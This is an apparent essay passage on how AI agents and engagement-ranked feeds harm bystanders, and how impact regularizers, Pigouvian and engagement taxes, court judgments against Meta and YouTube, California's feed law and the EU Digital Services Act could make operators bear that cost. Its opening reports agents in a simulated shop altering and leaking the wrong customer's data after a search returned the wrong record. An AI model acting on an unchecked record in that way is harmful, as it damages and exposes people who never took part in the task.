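Sometimes the best way to protect other people is to change the information an agent receives rather than its objective. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes agents in a simulated shop that changed the wrong customer's account and leaked that customer's data because a search had returned the wrong record first. The agents didn't know another customer was involved, so no weight on other people's welfare in their objective would have helped. Showing the agent every matching record reduced both problems. Having the server check the street the user gave before returning any record prevented both, as long as the user told the truth.

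### From gridworlds to a billion users

The exact calculations quickly become impossible as the number of states grows. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a room with 20 objects, each in one of two places, has about a million states and a trillion pairs. In the future-tasks experiments, the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural network approximation did run, and its agent caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the bonus. Attainable utility preservation needs only a sample of goals, and Alamdari and colleagues report that its inventors later made it work with a single extra goal in SafeLife, a more complicated game. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) judged the early results promising for some kinds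 of side effect but considered important problems unsolved.

Scale also changes the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares a clerk who misreads a supplier's page with an agent that does the same. The clerk places one bad order, while the agent places one every time the page influences it, until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent. Each of the agent's orders affects rivals, suppliers and workers who never agreed to it. A test that follows one agent through one task will miss most of this harm.

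For a platform with a billion users, Be Considerate would in principle need a billion value functions, and more for the people who don't use it. A feed also never finishes, so the operator would have to use the version for agents that act at the same time. That version adds other people's rewards at every step, so the operator would need to know them each time.

A cruder version is feasible now. A navigation company could treat drivers and residents as two groups, estimate the residents' losses from traffic counts and a yearly survey, and let a panel drawn from the whole city choose the coefficient. That takes two value functions instead of a billion. It would estimate the average resident's loss reasonably well but badly underestimate the loss of a night-shift nurse who sleeps while traffic passes.

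## Taxes, liability and legal duties that put the cost on the operator

A navigation company that let a citizen panel decide how much residents' losses count would probably earn less than a rival that ignored those losses. Governments and courts can reduce that disadvantage by making operators pay for the harm they do to others, or by giving every operator the same legal duties. Economists have studied such charges for about a century. Most of the court rulings and regulatory findings against feeds described here date from 2026, and few are final.

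### A charge equal to the harm

In the 1920s the economist Arthur Pigou argued that a government could correct an externality by taxing an activity according to the harm it does to others. Economists call such a tax a *Pigouvian* charge. Suppose the operator in the three-post example earns 1 cent per click and cares only about profit. The table shows its profit in cents per 1,000 showings.

| Post | Cost to others | Profit with no charge | With a charge equal to the harm | With a flat charge of 0.4 per click |
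| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (rumour) | 60 | 120 | 60 | 72 |
| B (recipe) | 0 | 80 | 80 | 48 |
| C (shortcut) | 90 | 100 | 10 | 60 |

With a charge equal to the harm, the profits per showing are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.01 cents, so the operator shows the recipe even if it doesn't care about the neighbour or the residents. Its most profitable ranking score is now *p*(1 − *e*), which subtracts the harm in full, and the company can no longer set the weight on other people's losses to zero.

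The flat charge takes 40% from every post, so the rumour is still the most profitable. A tax on profits or a fixed fine would have the same defect. If the operator owed 50 cents per 1,000 showings regardless of what it showed, its profits would be 70, 30 and 50.

A charge on harm also rewards an operator for reducing it. If the navigation company could cut its shortcut's cost to residents from 0.9 to 0.1 cents per click, the charge would fall from 90 to 10 and the shortcut would earn 90, more than the recipe. The shortcut would also be the better use of the slot, with a net value of 90 against 80. A ban on shortcuts would rule out this improvement.

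But the charge doesn't correct the difference between what readers click on and what they value, because advertisers would still pay for clicks. Suppose the rumour cost other people only 0.3 cents per click. The operator would keep 84 cents after paying a charge of 36, so it would choose the rumour over the recipe, even though the rumour would be worth 24 cents to readers and cost others 36.

Someone also has to estimate *e*. In the original example, the recipe wins if the charge on the rumour is more than a third of a cent per click, so a regulator could underestimate the true harm of half a cent by almost a third and still get the right result. But if the regulator wrongly charged the harmless recipe more than a quarter of a cent per click, the rumour would win again.

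### A tax on likes and shares

It is much easier to count likes than to put a monetary value on the harm a rumour causes. In *Ranking for engagement* (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2026), Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model an "engagement tax" that a platform would pay on each like or share. The tax is meant to work by changing how much weight the platform gives to likes and shares when it ranks posts.

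In the model, many users want to learn about something uncertain, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their prior views and the available news items each follow a bell curve centred on the truth. Users can tell which side an item is on before they click, but not how extreme it is. Most prefer items on their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top. Each user clicks on one item and may then highlight it, but only if it is within half a standard deviation of their own view.

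The crucial assumption is that people with extreme views highlight more. In the simplest version, the probability that a user is willing to highlight anything is

1 − e^(−*d*²/2)

where *d* is how many standard deviations the user's view lies from the line between the two sides. (Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) The probability is zero at the line, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. Germano and colleagues cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which the political news that people shared came disproportionately from the two extremes. Sport and entertainment showed no such pattern.

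The platform gives an item 1 point for a click and η more points for a highlight, and ranks items by their totals. Suppose 5% of people who click on a moderate item highlight it, as do 30% of those who click on an extreme one. When η is zero, both items earn 1 point per click. When η is 10, the moderate item earns 1.5 and the extreme one 4. The extreme item moves up the list, where more people click on it, including people who would never highlight it.

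Germano and colleagues show that raising η increases engagement, but also misinformation, which they define as the average distance between the truth and the items people click on, and polarization, which they define as the gap between what the two sides click on. In a simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarization from 1.8 to 2.8. The proof assumes that an item's average rank depends linearly on its expected popularity, an assumption their simulations support.

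With a tax of τ per highlight, the platform maximises

clicks + highlights − τ × highlights

The article concludes that as the tax τ rises, the platform chooses a lower ranking weight η, so misinformation and polarization fall. But the model's definitions imply that the platform switches abruptly from a high weight to zero. Every user clicks exactly once, so clicks are constant and the platform's profit is a constant plus (1 − τ) × highlights. Suppose 1,000 users produce 100 highlights when η is zero and 300 when it is very high. At a tax of 0.5, the platform earns 1,050 with the zero weight and 1,150 with the high one, so it keeps the high one. At a tax of 1.5, it earns 950 and 850, so it switches to zero. The tax therefore doesn't affect the ranking while it is below 1, the amount the platform earns from a highlight, and has its full effect as soon as it exceeds 1.

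Real platforms would probably respond more gradually, since a ranking also affects how much people click. They could respond in ways the model leaves out. A company that lost money on every like could remove the like button or rank by watch time instead. Germano and colleagues do consider a platform that personalises its feed more in response. In their model, this raises engagement and polarisation but hardly affects misinformation, so they suggest that a regulator may need to control personalisation as well.

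The tax can do harm where people with extreme views aren't more likely to share posts. If everyone is equally willing to highlight, most highlights come from the large group of people near the truth. Raising η from 0 to 100 then reduces misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7 and polarization from 1.8 to 1.3, so a tax that lowered η would make the feed worse. In the three-post example, suppose 24 of the recipe's 80 readers share it and 12 of the rumour's 120 do. A tax of 2 cents per share would cut the recipe's profit to 32 cents and the rumour's to 96. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing only political or health posts, where they expect the harm to be greatest. Somebody would have to decide which posts those are, but that is easier than deciding which posts are false.

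Germano and colleagues also assume in their model that the truth lies near the line between the two sides. They acknowledge that their results may change when it lies far from that line. In that case, posts that look extreme may be the accurate ones.

No platform has paid this tax, so the evidence concerns the mechanism. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" gave more weight to shares and reactions, in effect raising η. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, Germano and colleagues compare people who got political information online, particularly from Facebook, with people who didn't. After the change, the online group became more likely to report extreme positions and more affectively polarized, relative to the others. The two groups may have been diverging for other reasons, and the update also made the feed more personal. The Meta experiments of 2020 found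 no such effect on attitudes, but Germano and colleagues point out that the 2018 update changed everyone's feed, while the experiments changed only some people's.

A tax can also fall on the people who write the posts instead of on the operator. Lee and Sundaram (2026), in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, simulate a network where software bids on users' behalf for places in their followers' feeds. Each user has a limited budget, and the tax shrinks the budget of anyone who posts misinformation or abuse. This gives users a reason to stop, whereas research cited in the paper found that moving posts down a feed did not discourage people from writing them. But the system needs a quality score for every post, and Lee and Sundaram assume that existing classifiers can supply it.

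### Why damages rarely equal the harm

Courts assess harm after it has happened, so they can make an operator pay without setting a price in advance. The threat of damages works like a Pigouvian charge only if victims usually sue and win. If the neighbour in the rumour recovers her losses one time in ten, the operator's expected cost is 6 cents instead of 60, and the rumour still earns 114 cents, far more than the recipe. The recipe is more profitable only if she recovers her losses more than two times in three.

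*Punitive damages*, which a jury adds on top of compensation, can make up for the cases that never reach court. If one victim in ten recovers compensation, a total award of ten times the harm restores the right incentive. A total award of twice the harm does so only if half of all victims win.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded a 20-year-old woman $3 million in damages against Meta and YouTube and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial. Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta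 and YouTube a new trial in early June, and both appealed in July.

Six million dollars is a small sum for either company, but the verdict matters because thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. If 2,000 of them ended with the same award, the total would be $12 billion, and a company that expected to pay its share might well redesign its product. Most of those cases may fail or settle for much less, though. And because the plaintiffs are users, a verdict in their favour does not help other people who are harmed by what users read.

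The main legal obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects companies from liability for what other people post. The woman's lawyers therefore concentrated on design features such as autoplay. In August the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court weakened the protection by ruling that it is only a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, criticises this ruling because the protection's main benefit was to end bad cases early. A platform that wins after years of litigation has still paid its lawyers, and it may take down lawful posts to avoid the next case.

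### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico sued Meta over harm to children on its platforms. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated the state's law against unfair practices 75,000 times, mainly by misinforming young people about the risks. The penalty was $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then considered whether the platforms were a *public nuisance*, a legal category for interference with rights the public shares, such as health and safety.

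On 6 August New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), held that Facebook and Instagram were a nuisance. It reasoned that their purpose and effect was to optimise engagement, including in ways that harmed teenagers and strained public resources, and it compared Meta to a factory whose emissions harm the surrounding community. The court counted losses to families, schools, hospitals and the police as well as to users, so the ruling covers some of the people a ranking score leaves out.

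Meta argued that many other things damage young people's mental health. The court agreed but found it enough that the platforms were a substantial cause. A court can make that finding without knowing how much of the harm a feed caused. Setting a Pigouvian charge is much harder because it requires an estimate of that amount, and the experiments on adolescents' access to social media provide little evidence about the effect of ranking.

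The court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan, but the court allowed five years and also reduced the sum because other companies share the blame. Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024, so the fund comes to roughly $2,900 for each of them. Like the fixed fine in the three-post example, the amount Meta owes is the same whether its feed becomes better or worse, so it can influence the ranking only if Meta expects more such judgments.

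The state also asked for changes to the algorithm, and the court granted none. It called the requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" and gave three further reasons:

- An order about how Meta displays content would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech.
- It would interfere too much with the business, like putting a factory into receivership to stop its pollution.
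- Competitors use the same features and were not in court, so restricting Meta alone could damage it unreasonably.

The court did order changes to features around the feed for users under 18. Meta has to stop most notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes by default, and limit use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month. It must also never recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to the minor. This last rule restricts which accounts Meta recommends, but not how it ranks posts.

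Hiding the number of likes doesn't stop Meta from ranking by likes. The time limit comes closer to affecting the objective, because Meta gains nothing from a more absorbing feed once a teenager has used up the 90 hours. But the limit works out to three hours a day, and below that Meta's incentive is unchanged.

These measures apply only in New Mexico. Two days after the ruling, Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Meta had no deadline for introducing the measures and would appeal. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

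In another post, Masnick (2026) objects that the judge was making design decisions about products he doesn't understand, though he admits that Meta had proposed many of the changes. The court was aware of this problem and refused to appoint a monitor partly because the monitor would have to decide which pollutants to measure and how much of each to allow. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, praised the ruling but complained, according to News From The States, that decades-old laws still limit his ability to protect children online.

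### A law that restricts the feed itself

Judge Biedscheid thought that legislatures should deal with features the whole industry uses. California has done this with a law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge declined to block the law in August, finding that Google, TikTok and Meta had not shown that it infringed their First Amendment rights. The law also applies to competitors, so it avoids the unfairness that troubled the New Mexico court.

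The constitutional question is still open, and the two American protections create a dilemma for platforms. If a recommendation only passes along other people's speech, Section 230 may cover it. If it is the company's own speech, Section 230 doesn't apply, but the First Amendment may. The New Mexico court cited an earlier appeals ruling that treated TikTok's algorithm as the company's own speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) complains in the rest of its headline that recommending speech isn't protected. It is hard to see why a decision to show a post should be less expressive than a decision to remove it. However, a ranking that only predicts clicks may express very little, and a court could reasonably treat it differently from an editor's choice.

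Restricting personalisation doesn't make the operator account for any particular harm. A feed can still rank posts by general popularity, which is enough to spread extreme posts in the model by Germano and colleagues when η is high.

### Risk assessment in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to look for harm and reduce it. It doesn't set a price on harm or prescribe a ranking.

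Article 34 requires each of these platforms to assess the *systemic risks* of its service at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, children and people's mental well-being. The platform has to consider how its recommender system contributes to them. Article 35 requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as testing and adapting the recommender. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

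These duties can extend to the system's objective. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breached the Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission says this repeated exposure can harm mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. Its preliminary findings cover both TikTok's assessment of the risk and the company's measures against it.

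The complaint is about the ranking itself. TikTok could respond by lowering a sad video's score when the viewer has just watched several others, which would add a term to the formula. To address the risk to public debate, a platform could adopt one of the rankers from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

The Commission had also issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February, over features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and against Meta in July. TikTok rejected the February findings and said it would challenge them. A preliminary finding is an accusation with reasons, which the company can answer before the Commission decides.

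An Article 35 duty works somewhat like a limit on total harm in an operator's ranking formula, except that the law doesn't set a threshold for how much harm is too much. The operator makes the first estimate of its own risks, and it has better data than the regulator and an incentive to keep the estimate low. Independent auditors review the assessments each year, but they rely largely on the company's tests. Even an honest assessment will understate the risk if it relies on an A/B test that misses a harm shared by both groups.

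Access for outside researchers would help with this. The New Mexico judgment requires Meta to keep its research tools open and lets university oversight boards, not Meta, decide which researchers qualify.

### Which instruments reach the objective

| Instrument | What the operator pays for or has to do | Effect on the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge equal to the harm | Pays for each unit of harm | Direct, if someone can price the harm |
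| Flat charge per click | Pays for every click | None |
| Engagement tax | Pays for likes and shares | Lowers their weight, if the tax is high enough |
| Damages, as in Los Angeles | Pays users who sue and win | Only through fear of later cases |
| New Mexico judgment | Pays a fixed sum and changes features for minors | None on the order of posts |
| California's feed law | Limits personalisation for minors | Direct, but not aimed at a particular harm |
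| Digital Services Act | Assesses systemic risks and reduces them | Potentially direct, with the operator choosing how |

Any tax, liability rule or legal duty that changes the ranking also affects speech. Suppose a newspaper's report on a corrupt official would get 90 clicks in 1,000 showings, and the public gains far more from it than the advertising is worth. With accurate charges on the three other posts, the report would earn 90 cents and take the slot from the recipe. If the official's threat to sue added an expected cost of 0.2 cents per click, the report would earn 72 cents and lose the slot. The operator pays for the possible harm but doesn't collect the public benefit, so it has too little reason to show the report. A government that sets the charges could also use them against its critics, which is a strong argument for charging only for harms that an outsider can verify.

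Firms can also comply with a rule without achieving its purpose. Precise rules, such as a requirement to hide the number of likes, are easy to check but also easy to satisfy without changing the ranking. Broad duties cover the ranking but leave room for firms to respond with long reports that change little. The Digital Services Act would be harder to satisfy only on paper if the Commission required platforms to test alternative rankings in whole regions and publish the results.

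For public debate, a duty of that kind seems better than a tax, because nobody can yet put a credible price on a post, and setting one would mean judging what the post says. Traffic is easier to tax because a city can count cars. If navigation companies had to report how many drivers they sent down a residential street, the city could charge them for each one, and their apps would stop recommending the shortcut.
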